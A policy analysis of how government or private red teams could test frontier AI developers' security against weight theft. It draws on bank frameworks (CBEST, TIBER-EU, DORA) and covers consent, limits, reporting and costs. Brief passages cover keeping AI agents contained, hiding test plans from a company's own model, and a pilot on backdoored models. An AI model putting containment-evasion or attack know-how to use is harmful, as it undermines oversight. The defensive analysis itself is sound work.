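VandeHei also describes a case in which intelligence officials did fear theft by China. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked the companies to pause this work, though it is unclear whether all of them did. A pause limits how much new material there is to steal but does not protect what is already on the companies' servers. A test attack on the research systems holding this work would have shown how easily China could take it, but VandeHei mentions no such test.

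He considers the NSA the only federal agency with the skill and staff to red-team top models. If so, a programme of attacks on developers might have to compete with model testing for some of the same people. Model testing would probably take priority, because it has a deadline when a developer is waiting to release something, while security tests can be postponed.

### The White House Accord and its deadlines

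On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. The signatories, which Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, list, are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control to which they committed:

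- **Internal controls** that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep the model from hacking other systems
- **An internal team** that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems it finds
- **An independent external auditor or evaluator** that assesses whether the controls are working
- **An independent committee of the board** that receives reports from the other three and makes sure the company fixes the problems

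The Accord creates no legal duties. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". The text refers vaguely to future laws or regulations, which leaves room for stricter rules.

It originally had no dates. The companies later agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, and the White House published them on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company must form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, each must have minimum internal standards for those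 controls and should aim to hold a meeting of the board committee.

These steps are in an awkward order. If Alder had signed, it would have to choose an auditor a month before it had to decide what the auditor would measure it against. The audit has no completion deadline, so a company could meet every deadline without an auditor having examined anything.

The choice of auditor also matters. In *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), the head of a cybersecurity assessment firm argues that the Accord has a giant loophole and asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assessments, so it would benefit from strict rules about who may do the work, but the question is still fair. The published commitments require the auditor to be independent and external but do not mention the skills it needs, and a firm that is good at reading records may have nobody who can break into a network.

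### Could the Accord's auditors attack a developer?

The published commitments do not require the auditor to run or commission an attack, though a company could ask for one, because nothing in them limits what the auditor may examine. The auditor's job is to assess the controls in the first layer, which exist to detect and contain dangerous behaviour by a model. An auditor could do that properly without finding out who can copy the model's weights.

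The reference to cybersecurity risks does not change this much. It appears beside biological and chemical threats, as a kind of harm that a model might help to cause, though theft is arguably a cybersecurity risk too. The task force's early work had a similar focus. When it began in October, it told developers to report rogue behaviour by their models, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

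The Accord's strongest support for a test attack is its commitment to keep models from hacking other systems. To check this, an auditor could place testers inside Alder's research network and have them try to reach the internet or send out a file. RAND's manual test at SL4 also starts from inside, on the server that holds the weights. A barrier that keeps an AI agent in may also keep a thief from getting the weights out, so one exercise could test both. The Accord gives no similar support for a break-in from outside, an attempt to bribe an engineer or an attack through a supplier. The omission of suppliers may be serious, because OpenAI said in 2023 that it shared the weights of unreleased models with Microsoft, which did not sign the Accord.

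The easiest way to cover theft would be to include it in the standards due on 31 January. If Alder adopted a standard that an OC3 team must be unable to copy or alter its weights, its auditor would have to check whether Alder met it, and would probably have to hire a red team to do so. If Alder's standards covered only the behaviour of its models, the auditor would have no reason to look at anything else. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop shared standards, so all six could adopt the same rule, and none would have to pay for testing that its competitors avoided.

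The fourth layer would help with repairs, because it makes the board committee responsible for them. Directors can put far more pressure on a chief executive than a visiting NSA team could. But directors might also decide that a costly repair can wait, and outsiders might not hear of it.

The administration could connect the Accord to the June memorandum without a new order. Clayton chairs the task force that agreed the deadlines, and the memorandum instructs him, among other officials, to form security partnerships with developers. He could offer each of the six companies a red-team exercise through the AI Security Center, with the company's auditor observing and reporting to the board. The exercises would need the companies' consent, and their December commitments do not oblige them to give it.

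## Consent, limits and secrecy of the test

If the NSA offers Alder a red-team exercise and Alder's chief executive wants to accept, the two sides still have to agree on who may know about the attack, what the testers may touch, when they must stop and what happens to anything they take. Without these terms, the testers could ruin a training run, a guard could call the police, and a working copy of Birch could end up on a tester's laptop.

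The AI proposals leave most of these points open. Financial regulators have settled most of them because they have arranged test attacks on working banks for more than a decade.

### The rules for attacking a bank

The oldest scheme is Britain's CBEST, which regulators have used since 2014 on firms that matter to the whole financial system, according to the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*. The European Central Bank (ECB) and the EU's national central banks published a similar framework, TIBER-EU, in May 2018 and let each country decide whether to adopt it (ECB, *TIBER-EU*). The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, made such tests compulsory for important financial firms. TIBER-EU now serves as a handbook for the compulsory tests, but only DORA and its technical standards are binding, according to the ECB's guide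 for large banks (2025).

DORA calls the exercise a "threat-led penetration test", but it is really a red-team exercise. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) sets out the sequence:

1. The authority notifies the firm in writing. Within six months, the firm forms a small team to manage the test, settles the scope and hires its testers.
2. Outside threat-intelligence specialists work out who might attack the firm and how, and write at least three scenarios.
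3. The testers attack for at least 12 weeks.
4. The attackers and the defenders write separate reports, then go through the attack together step by step.
5. The firm writes a summary and a repair plan, and the authority certifies that the test followed the rules.

A CBEST follows much the same course and takes 9 to 12 months on average, according to the Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide*. It can start because the regulator has put the firm on its list, because the firm requests it, or because the regulator wants to check repairs after something has gone wrong. The third trigger would be useful for AI developers too. Under such a rule, the government could have asked Anthropic to take a test after contractors gained access to its models in April 2026.

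### Who authorises the attack and who knows about it

At a bank, the board or an equivalent body approves the written scope, and the authority then validates it. A "control team" of senior employees makes the day-to-day decisions. CBEST usually admits one expert to this team for each system under test, and the regulator must approve anyone who joins or leaves. The security staff who defend the bank are not told about the test until the attack is over. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) explains that people who expect an attack are more alert than usual, which would distort the result.

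The control team includes people at the top of the chain for reporting security incidents. If a guard or analyst spots the testers, the report reaches someone who knows about the test before anyone calls the police or warns other banks. A similar arrangement might have prevented the espionage investigation of an NSA lawyer during Eligible Receiver 97.

Alder could copy all of this. Its control team might consist of the chief executive, the head of security, a lawyer, and one engineer each for the training cluster and the servers that hold the weights. The team would also have to keep its plans off every system that Birch can read, a precaution that banks' rules do not mention. Alder's staff use Birch in their daily work, and if Birch can search the company's messages and documents, it could reveal the test to anyone who asks the right question.

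The authority also assigns a test manager, who follows the whole exercise but does not run it. The bank remains responsible for the test and any damage it causes. If the bank warns its defenders or otherwise cheats, the manager can refuse to certify the test.

British and European practice differ on whether the manager may also supervise the bank. CBEST teams include supervisors, who use the results to judge the firm's security. The EU strongly encourages authorities to separate the two jobs during the test. The European approach would suit Alder better, because the NSA reportedly has a say in whether developers may release their models. Alder would hesitate to open its research network to people who might use what they saw in that decision.

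### Limits on systems, methods and people

A TIBER-EU test starts from the functions a bank cannot do without, normally no more than ten. For each system behind those functions, the control team sets at least one "flag", an objective that the testers try to reach. The testers may enter through any part of the bank's computer network. At least one scenario must involve stealing information, one altering it and one interrupting a service.

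This rule would apply to AI developers almost unchanged. Alder's flags could be copying Birch's weights, altering them and disabling the training cluster. RAND's tests cover only copying, so a developer that adopted the bank rule would also learn how well it withstands the other two attacks.

Banks' tests take place on live systems, so it is important to decide how far the testers may go. TIBER-EU contracts forbid them to destroy equipment without permission, change data in an uncontrolled way or deliberately interrupt a critical function. In a CBEST test, they may reach the point from which they could do the damage, but must stop there. Alder's testers could likewise show that they controlled the data centre's cooling without switching it off. For the theft, they would take a marked dummy file, because copying the real weights would create the stolen copy that Alder fears. IAPS would keep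 attempts to corrupt a model away from live training runs, a sensible exception even if the break-in happens on the real network.

The rules on how testers treat people are stricter. Testers may deceive staff by email, telephone or in person, enter the firm under a false identity and search criminal websites for employees' passwords, if lawyers have checked that each method is legal. They may not blackmail, threaten or bribe anyone. Few people would want to work for a company that allowed this, but the ban means the test leaves out some of the methods that RAND's experts thought most likely to work for a state.

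The CBEST guide offers a partial substitute by asking firms to consider involving real employees, with their own user profiles and devices, when they simulate a malicious insider. Alder could ask one of its engineers to play an employee recruited by a foreign intelligence service. Unlike RAND's tests with an employee's credentials, this would show whether nearby colleagues noticed anything wrong.

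Alder can permit attacks only on what it controls. It could let testers attack its own laptops, but an engineer's home computer belongs to the engineer, who would have to agree separately and would then know about the test. The home network might be a spy's easiest way in, so the testers could assume that a spy had already broken into it and start the test from there.

Britain and the EU also treat physical break-ins differently. CBEST gives physical attacks as an example of what a test may exclude. TIBER-EU lets testers enter a building to reach the network or plant a device if the firm formally consents. An AI developer needs the European version because its most valuable asset sits on machines that someone could physically reach. If the guards are armed, the control team would also need a quick way to tell them that the intruders are testers.

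An American intelligence agency would need legal authority to attack a private company, even with the company's consent. It might also keep its best methods out of the exercise, because it could lose the use of them once Alder's staff had seen them.

### Cloud providers and other outsiders

Alder rents its data centre, so the test also needs the landlord's consent. British testers must have permission for every system they attack, or they could break the Computer Misuse Act. TIBER-EU recommends that banks write a right to test into their contracts with technology suppliers. Alder should add this right to its lease at the next renewal, because the landlord has more reason to agree while it is trying to keep Alder as a tenant.

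DORA goes further by requiring the bank to make sure that any supplier within the test's scope takes part, and the bank remains responsible for following the rules. The supplier's security staff, like the bank's, are not supposed to know about the test. One or two of the supplier's employees may therefore have to join the control team, and each added person makes a leak more likely.

The European Union's *Advanced testing of ICT tools, systems and processes based on TLPT* (2022) allows a "pooled" test when testing a supplier for one customer could disrupt its service to other customers or expose their data. The supplier hires the testers, several banks share the exercise, and one of the banks directs it.

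A pooled test would suit a cloud company that hosts several AI developers, because one attack on its buildings and staff could serve them all. But a developer that directed the test would learn about weaknesses in the facilities that hold its competitors' models, and some cloud companies are competitors too, since they train their own frontier models. An outside auditor or a government agency would be a safer director. The pooled test would also need to stay out of each developer's private systems, which the developers could test separately.

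Customers are outsiders too, and nobody can ask all of them for permission. A tester who gets into Alder's servers may come across customers' private conversations with its models. Alder could create fake accounts for the testers to find and forbid them to look inside any others.

### When the attack stops

The control team may halt a bank test at any time if it fears damage. It may also suspend the test if the testers find a real intruder, as the NSA's testers did in 1997. Alder should make this suspension automatic, since its investigators would otherwise struggle to tell the intruder's activity from the testers'.

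If an employee detects the testers beyond doubt, the control team proposes a way to continue the exercise in secret. As a last resort, the attackers and defenders finish the scenario together. This makes good use of the remaining weeks, but the bank can no longer learn whether its staff would have noticed the rest of the attack.

Testers who get stuck can ask for a "leg-up", such as a login or a description of the internal network. The control team and the test manager must both approve it, and the testers record it in their report.

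TIBER-EU advises against giving testers leg-ups that switch off a security control or take them straight to a flag. This conflicts with RAND's layer tests, which begin with the other layers disabled or bypassed. Alder would therefore do better to run a secret attack under rules like those for banks and, separately, layer tests that its engineers know about.

A serious flaw may also turn up partway through the test. Leaving it open keeps the test realistic, but a real thief could find it in the meantime. In a CBEST test, threat-intelligence specialists who find a major weakness must tell the control team at once, and the bank may repair it. The testers can then proceed as if the flaw were still there, so that the repair does not put them at a disadvantage. Alder should always repair a flaw that exposes model weights.

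### The data taken and the report

EU rules require testers to delete the passwords and keys they obtained, remove any backdoors they installed and dispose safely of other data. TIBER-EU contracts must also require testers to meet security standards at least as strict as the bank's. Under the same rule, if Alder protected its weights at SL4, a red-team firm that kept its notes on an ordinary office network would not qualify. Few private firms are likely to meet this condition, but Alder should insist on it, because tested instructions for stealing Birch would be nearly as valuable to a spy as Birch itself.

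Deletion protects ideas less well than it protects data such as a bank's payment records, from which a tester is unlikely to remember anything useful to a competitor. A tester who reads about a better training method may remember it for years, and could later work for another developer. Alder could have the testers prove they reached a research folder by copying a marker left there, without opening the documents. It might also ask them not to work for its competitors for a time, though testers with the right skills are scarce and may refuse.

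After the attack ends, the testers have four weeks to write their report and the defenders have ten weeks to deliver theirs. Once the authority has checked both reports, the bank has eight weeks to submit a summary and a repair plan. The plan may therefore not be finished until more than four months after the attack. That would be too slow for Alder, which might release a new model in the meantime, though it could still begin urgent repairs during the test.

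CBEST requires a bank to remove people's names and technical details, such as the names of its servers, from a report before sharing it with the regulator. The regulator learns that a weakness exists, how serious it is and when the bank expects to fix it, but receives much less help in exploiting it. Supervisors then follow the repairs, typically for six to 12 months. Alder could give a government body the same kind of report. This would protect Alder only if private testers had carried out the attack, because the NSA would already know the details of an attack it had carried out itself.

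British regulators also publish anonymous lessons for the whole industry every year, as in the Bank of England's *2024 CBEST thematic* (2024). The 2025 lessons included poorly configured systems, according to American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics*. There are enough large financial firms for such a finding to be useful without identifying any one of them. There are only about five frontier developers, so a similar list for AI would have to wait for several rounds of tests and include only general faults like this one. Even so, a short public list would help smaller AI companies more than the classified results that IAPS proposes.

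### Testers, timing and the missing supervisor

The EU's standards for testers look strict. An outside team needs a manager with at least five years' experience of such testing and at least two other members with two years each. The company supplying the team must provide five references and carry insurance against misconduct and negligence. Large banks must use only outside testers. Other firms may use their own staff but must hire outsiders for every third test. In Britain, the regulator accredits the companies that do the testing.

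These rules would carry over, but their requirements are low for state-grade testing. A team of three could meet the EU's minimum, which is small even compared with RAND's OC3 class. The rules also don't require any experience with AI systems. Insurance could be a bigger obstacle, since insurers would struggle to price the risk of a mistake that released a frontier model's weights.

Another British rule deserves copying because the company under test chooses and hires the testers. The testers must tell the regulator if the company tries to leave weak systems out of the scope, warns its security staff or presses for a favourable report. The company must also report testers who manipulate the results. Alder's testers would need somebody to report such conduct to, and there is currently no obvious candidate.

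The authority can shorten or lengthen DORA's three-year interval between tests for a particular bank. The ECB chose the same interval for TIBER-EU because of the resources and cost of testing, but three years is far too long for AI developers. In that time Alder might train several generations of models and move them to new data centres. A full test every year, with smaller ones after major changes, would fit better, though a process that takes 9 to 12 months would leave little time between full tests. Alder could save time by keeping the same control team and contracts each year.

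The supervisor would be the hardest feature to reproduce. A bank needs permission to operate, and the authority that oversees its test belongs to a system that can put pressure on the bank if it neglects the repairs. American AI developers have no equivalent supervisor. CAISI works with them by agreement, and the auditors required by the White House Accord will be private firms that the developers hire. CAISI or an auditor could act as test manager, approving the scope and checking that nobody warned the defenders, but could not enforce the quick repairs that Nevo wants.

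An official certificate might give Alder a reason to cooperate. EU countries can accept one another's certificates, so a bank with branches in five of them need not take five separate tests. If the US, Britain and the EU all wanted to test Alder, it would have good reason to want one test that satisfied all three. But the governments would first have to agree on common rules and trust one another with the results.

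### What the AI proposals settle

The AI proposals are less detailed than the banks' rules. In the table, "the June memorandum" means the national security memorandum of June 2026, which provides for voluntary security partnerships.

| Question | What the proposals provide | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Who authorises the test? | IAPS starts with volunteers; the June memorandum covers "willing" companies | Neither specifies who signs for the company. Aschenbrenner, Harris and Harris, Nevo, and Gekker and colleagues do not explain how it would consent |
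| Who may know? | The June memorandum allows "joint" exercises | Whether the company's defenders may know. IAPS has no rule either |
| What is off limits? | IAPS protects live training runs; Nevo permits physical intrusion and deception of staff | IAPS does not specify what intelligence teams may do to employees |
| How do suppliers agree? | RAND wants suppliers with sensitive access to be about as secure as the developer | RAND requires no test of them. IAPS does not discuss their consent |
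| When does the attack stop? | IAPS reduces the attackers' advantages from round to round | IAPS has no rule for halting a round, and RAND sets no duration |
| Who holds the data taken? | No specific rule | IAPS, Nevo, and Gekker and colleagues do not bar testers from sharing their notes |
| Who sees the report? | IAPS would classify it and share anonymous lessons; Gekker and colleagues suggest cleared assessors and levels of disclosure | Aschenbrenner, Arnold and Nevo do not cover access to reports |

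A lawyer could fill most of the gaps in a few weeks by adapting the banks' contracts. The gaps concerning suppliers and stolen ideas would take longer, because the banks' rules do not fully cover them.

### Volunteering, contracts and compulsion

A developer might agree to all these terms because it wants the test, because a contract requires it or because the law does.

Voluntary testing needs no new law and produces the most cooperation. A company that wants to learn from the test will supply accounts and documents promptly and help the testers when they get stuck. But companies can refuse, and those with the weakest security have the most reason to. EU lawmakers writing DORA thought it unlikely that parts of the financial sector without testing schemes would adopt them voluntarily on a meaningful scale. AI companies may be more willing because they have valuable secrets to protect, but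 a developer racing to release a model can keep postponing the test.

Attaching the test to federal contracts gives the government more leverage. A customer can reasonably ask for proof that nobody has altered the model it is buying, and the company agrees to the test when it signs. IAPS sees government purchasing as a way to encourage better security without heavy-handed regulation. But the leverage depends on the government being willing to stop buying. If Alder's model were the best available and soldiers already relied on it, the Pentagon would be reluctant to stop using it over a postponed test, and Alder and its competitors would know this. The condition would be most convincing before the first contract, when the government has little to lose by choosing another supplier.

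If the law compels testing, every frontier developer must take part, including those that sell nothing to the government, so no company falls behind by spending months on a test its competitors avoid. But an intelligence agency could then force its way into a private company's most secret research. That might alarm even people who want better security at AI developers, particularly if the same agency can delay a model's release.

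Congress could address this objection by adapting the rules for banks. DORA requires a bank to undergo the test but lets it hire the testers, and the authority checks that they are qualified. A law for AI developers could require regular attacks by private teams, up to the level of attacker that such teams can imitate well, and allow the NSA to attack only developers that agree to it. The compulsory tests would cover OC3 and perhaps some OC4 attackers. Developers would be less well tested against the most capable states, but the public would be more likely to accept the law.

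A reluctant company that is compelled to take the test can still undermine it, however, by describing its systems badly, choosing easy flags and taking weeks to provide each leg-up. The EU tries to prevent this by having the authority validate the scope and by withholding the certificate if the company does not conduct the test in the right spirit. An American law would need to grant similar powers, and the officials using them would need to understand AI companies well enough to notice when one is being unhelpful.

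### What developers have said

Meserole, the director of the Frontier Model Forum, testified about AI security to a House subcommittee in June 2026. The forum is the developers' trade body, and its six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. He supported red-teaming in general but did not discuss whether government teams should attack developers. That omission does not imply opposition, because the forum has a policy against lobbying and he had said he would not argue for specific measures.

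Meserole wanted agencies to make clear how they treat sensitive information that companies give them voluntarily, including when the public might be able to obtain it. A developer would want the same clarity about a red-team report, which would be far more sensitive than most of what it shares now. He also asked for guidance on what companies may tell one another under antitrust and export-control law. Without that guidance, lawyers might stop developers from sharing the lessons of a test.

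He preferred building on existing channels, such as the voluntary agreements with CAISI, to creating new institutions. He argued that this would be quicker and that developers already know the people involved. But those agreements do not provide for an attack on a developer's network. A new testing programme could use CAISI as its point of contact and still need the NSA or private firms to carry out the attacks.

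Some developers have accepted outside scrutiny. Anthropic plans to work with outside red teams, OpenAI plans to have government agencies test Astra, and both companies have promised to hire auditors. Neither company says in these commitments whether it would accept an attack by a government team.

Anthropic complained that RAND had reviewed its security without access to its internal systems. The complaint may help anyone negotiating a test, because it is also an argument for giving qualified testers that access.

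## What the tests would cost and who would pay

None of the proposals gives a price for a test attack on a developer's defences. They do include some large sums for related work, which readers could easily mistake for the price of a test.

### The figures in the proposals

| Figure | Who proposes it | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| $84 million a year | IAPS | CAISI, which tests models |
| $250 million | Miyazono | A pilot that looks for hidden tampering with models |
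| Tens of billions of dollars | Nevo | Secure data centres |

The last two are especially easy to confuse because both were published by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, in the same essay series. Miyazono's essay is about models with hidden triggers. The $250 million would pay red teams to test how leading developers select their data and what they do to a model after its main training, and defending teams to assess tools for preventing tampering. The essay does not divide the money between attack and defence, and the pilot would not include an attempt to steal a model's weights.

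A new AI Security Office, separate from the NSA's AI Security Center, would run the pilot. It would have fewer than 200 full-time staff and spend about 80 percent of the programme's money on outside organisations. If that split applied to the pilot, the office would keep $50 million, or $250,000 for each of 200 employees. That would cover roughly one year, so a longer pilot would need a smaller staff. If the pilot succeeded, Congress could expand it into a multi-billion-dollar programme that also looked for weaknesses in hardware supply chains and software infrastructure. That search would be closer to a test of a developer's defences, but IFP does not estimate its cost.

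The tens of billions in Nevo's proposal would pay for building full-scale data centres at SL5. The government would own them and run them with private partners, as the Department of Energy does with its national laboratories. Nevo lists the quarterly attacks separately and does not price them. Aschenbrenner, Harris and Harris, IAPS, and Gekker and colleagues do not price their tests either.

### An estimate from RAND's budgets

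A cost estimate can start from RAND's attacker classes, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint. A state's standard operation (OC4) costs up to $10 million, and its highest-priority operation (OC5) costs up to $1 billion. IAPS names five frontier developers, so this section assumes that the programme covers five.

One OC4 attack a year on each developer would cost a total of $50 million, at $10 million per attack. Quarterly attacks would cost the same per year if each used 100 people for three months, a quarter of a full operation. If each quarterly attack had the full $10 million budget, the total would be $200 million a year.

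These sums are probably too low for anyone who has to hire the testers. RAND's OC4 budget works out at $100,000 per person for a year's work, including expenses, and experienced testers cost more. The budgets for the other classes work out higher. OC3 allows ten people up to $1 million for "several months", which comes to $300,000 per person-year if the work takes four months. OC5 comes to about $330,000 if the work takes three years. At $300,000 per person-year, a full OC4 attack would cost $30 million.

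| Attack on each of five developers | People needed at any time | Yearly total at RAND's budgets | Yearly total at $300,000 per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC4, one attack lasting a year | 500 | $50 million | $150 million |
| OC4, four attacks lasting three months each | 500 | $50 million | $150 million |
| OC5, one attack lasting three years | 5,000 | $1.7 billion | $1.5 billion |

A government could afford the OC4 programme. Its $150 million cost is about 4 percent of the Pentagon's 2020 budget for cyber operations, which RAND puts at no less than $3.7 billion. An OC5 programme would take more than 40 percent of that budget. A single OC5 operation could cost more than North Korea spends on cyber operations in a year, allegedly $400 million to $800 million according to RAND. Congress probably would not pay for five such operations as exercises.

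Neither set of totals includes a state's existing infrastructure, which a private firm would have to do without or have the developer simulate.

### What insider access saves

Testers can save much of this money by starting with access and information that a state would need months to obtain. Suppose Alder gives its testers the system's design, several employee accounts and control of one server that a state could plausibly have taken over. The testers no longer need people to find a way in, build break-in tools or cultivate informants. If 20 people can then do the work in three months, the test takes five person-years and costs $1.5 million. Testing all five developers would cost $7.5 million a year if done annually, or $30 million a year if done quarterly.

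The figure of 20 people is an assumption, and a complicated network might need 40. Even then, the test would cost a tenth as much as a full OC4 attack.

Starting a test inside saves money but makes it somewhat less realistic. Alder doesn't learn how hard the break-in would have been or whether anyone would have noticed it, and the testers may start in the wrong place.

Alder could deal with the last problem by running more of the cheaper tests, each from a different starting point. It could run 20 of them for the price of one full OC4 attack. They would probably find more faults, because a team that has to break in examines only the routes it takes. The full attack is better for finding out whether Alder's staff notice an intruder.

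A programme could combine the two by giving every developer one test with insider access each year and drawing lots to select one of the five for a full OC4 attack. This would cost $37.5 million a year in total. All five developers would have to agree to the full attack in advance. Only the control team at the chosen company would know the result of the draw, so security staff at every company would have a reason to stay alert.

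### Two checks on the estimate

The price of bank tests provides a rough check on the rate of $300,000 per person-year. There is no official price list, but SureCloud, a vendor in this market, puts a threat-led test of a bank at £200,000 or more, compared with £10,000 to £50,000 for most ordinary penetration tests. At $300,000 per person-year, the EU's minimum of three testers for 12 weeks would cost about $210,000. Preparation, threat intelligence and the report would add to that, so the rate seems about right, though SureCloud's figure is a minimum and comes from a vendor.

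The comparison also shows that a bank's test is far from state-grade. Alder's test with insider access would cost roughly six times SureCloud's minimum, and a full OC4 attack would cost more than 100 times that minimum. A developer that budgeted for a bank-style test would get a competent small team that might imitate criminals well, but not a state.

Eligible Receiver 97, a defence exercise, provides a check on this estimate. Its team of 25 spent three and a half months, or about seven person-years, studying the Pentagon's networks. At the same rate, that would cost $2.2 million today. The team got in without inside help, so a small budget can be enough when defences are poor. Against a well-defended developer, the same team might spend its whole budget without getting past the first layer of security.

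### Costs beyond the testers' fees

If an agency runs the test, the zero-days it uses up are among the costs that don't appear on the testers' invoice. An agency can normally use the same zero-day many times, but not once it has reported the flaw for repair. At RAND's example price of $500,000, using up one in each of 20 quarterly exercises would cost $10 million a year. The loss could be much greater if the agency was using the flaw against an important foreign target. But models such as OpenAI's Astra can now find zero-days, so others may discover the flaws in the agency's stock sooner anyway, which makes giving one up a smaller loss than it was a few years ago.

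Alder would also have to pay for its own staff's time. If the five members of its control team each spent half their time on the test for nine months, and ten engineers each spent a month answering questions and going through the results, the work would take 2.7 person-years. At $500,000 per employee per year, that would cost about $1.4 million, nearly as much as the testers' fee for the version with insider access.

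An accident during a test could cost more than either. If GPT-4's $78 million training run had lasted 90 days, each day the cluster stood idle would have cost about $870,000. That supports IAPS's choice to keep attempts to corrupt a model away from live training runs.

Repairs are the hardest cost to predict. Closing an unused account costs almost nothing, but fixing some faults may mean redesigning a building. A $1.5 million test could easily lead to $50 million of work. Developers know this, which gives them a reason to avoid looking for faults, and subsidising the test would do little to change that.

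### The shortage of military red teams

Funding for the tests may be easier to find than people to run them. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, reports on whether the armed forces have what they need to test their systems properly. Breaking Defense (2022) quoted the office's finding that military red teams were "stretched thin by high demand" and lacked the staff and resources to routinely imitate sophisticated attacks by near-peer states. The office wanted more resources for the teams, and automation to reduce their workload.

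The problem remained four years later. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources*, from its report for fiscal 2025, describes rising demand for adversarial cyber testing and calls for more red teams, fully staffed and trained in the latest methods. A team sent to an AI developer would need expertise in cloud systems and in the use of AI in attack and defence, and the report lists both among the subjects in which cyber test teams need more expertise.

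DOT&E has an interest in asking for more testers, and the teams it describes mostly test the military's own systems. The NSA's operators are a different group and may be less stretched. But a programme for AI developers would recruit from the same small supply of experienced people, and hiring from military red teams would reduce the testing of weapons and command networks.

Test supervisors are also scarce. According to GAO, the US government's audit office, cuts after a May 2025 memorandum reduced DOT&E's capacity to oversee testing of 173 weapon systems. A programme for AI developers would also need test managers who understand an attack well enough to notice when a company or its testers are cheating.

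This shortage strengthens the case for insider access. Full OC4 attacks on five developers would take 500 people a full year, while the cheaper tests would take 100 people three months. The combined programme would take 125 person-years.

### AI models as attackers

AI could ease the shortage by doing some of the work. Senator Mark Warner told a Senate hearing on 11 June 2026 that an AI model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He cited General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA and Cyber Command, as his source.

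Later that month an official gave the Associated Press a more cautious account. *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026) reports that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had used the company's Mythos model to test highly secure government systems. The work was part of Project Glasswing, an Anthropic initiative with technology companies to secure critical software. Mythos identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but the official said this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (Constantin, 2026) also describes a red-team test, not an outside breach.

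The official's version is more believable than Warner's, because Warner was repeating what somebody else had told him and could easily have changed "found flaws in" to "broke into" in a short remark at a hearing. But the official spoke anonymously, and both the NSA and Anthropic declined to comment, so neither version has much public support. The missing details matter even more for a cost estimate, since neither Warner nor the official explained how much access Mythos had at the start, how many people worked with it or what the computing cost. Searching source code supplied by a system's owner is much easier for a model than starting outside a classified network.

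Other experts doubt that Mythos is exceptional. The same Associated Press story describes a letter to the government from more than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives, who considered the Mythos models "quite good" at finding flaws and turning them into attacks, but "not uniquely good". They wanted the government to lift its restrictions on Anthropic's latest models, so they had a reason to play down the danger. But many of them regularly used other models, including open-source ones, for security audits. If they are right, many red teams and attackers can already benefit from AI.

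Relying on one supplier would be a mistake in any case. In June the government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled them for all customers to comply. The same month, parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). A red team that lost its main tool halfway through a three-month test might have to start again.

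The programme would also face a conflict of interest that tests of banks or government networks don't have, because the best hacking models come from the companies it would test. If testers used Mythos against OpenAI through Anthropic's ordinary service, details of OpenAI's weaknesses would pass through a competitor's computers. If they used it against Anthropic, Anthropic would control the model attacking it. Testers could avoid both problems by running a copy on government machines, if the supplier agreed, or by using an open-weight model, which might be less capable.

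How much AI would save depends on how much of an attack is technical. Suppose that 60 of the 100 people in an OC4 team work on software and networks, and the other 40 deceive staff, enter buildings and run the operation. If AI allowed 20 people to do the work of the 60, the team would shrink from 100 people to 60 and the cost would fall from $30 million to $18 million, plus the cost of computing. But AI can't do the physical work, such as entering Alder's data centre disguised as an electrician. It also can't speed up tests that are slow for other reasons, such as waiting to see whether anyone notices an intruder.

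Foreign intelligence services can make the same savings and use them to attack more often or with more skill. AI therefore makes it cheaper to imitate the state attackers that RAND described in 2024, but perhaps not the ones that developers will face in 2027. Nevo expects attackers to adopt new AI tools faster than defenders, who often need evaluations and approvals first. Keeping a testing programme's budget and using AI to run stronger attacks would be wiser than cutting the budget by 40 percent.

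### Government, the developer or an industry pool

Whoever pays for a test will influence how thorough it is. Nevo's economic argument supports government funding. If much of the harm from a stolen or altered model would fall on the public, the public has a reason to pay to prevent it. More developers would also volunteer if the tests were free. But an agency with a fixed budget could save money by running shorter, weaker attacks, and a developer that pays nothing has little reason to use the testers' time well. Taxpayers might also object to buying security advice for companies that can afford their own.

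If the developer pays, as banks do for their own tests, the cost falls on the company whose secrets the test protects. But the company would prefer a cheap team and an easy test, and a security firm that hopes for more work has a reason to write a lenient report. American AI developers have no regulator to prevent this. A fixed price would also be harder on small companies. OpenAI could easily afford $1.5 million, but a start-up that had trained one dangerous model by an efficient new method might struggle to raise it.

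An industry pool would collect money from every developer and assign the testers itself. Testers would then not need to please the company they were attacking, and a developer that had already paid would save nothing by refusing a test. The pool could also afford things that no company would buy alone, such as a mock data centre or a team on call all year. DOT&E asks for something similar for the military, including realistic copies of the networks that its cyber tests target. However, the pool's members would all benefit from mild tests and would probably control its budget. If the pool were voluntary, the least secure developer could also stay out.

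A compulsory levy on developers, managed by an outside body, would solve most of these problems. It could fund the yearly insider-access tests, and Congress could base each developer's share on its computing spending so that small companies pay less. The government would pay for any work by its own agencies, because only it can judge whether a zero-day or a team of operators is better used in a test or against a foreign target.

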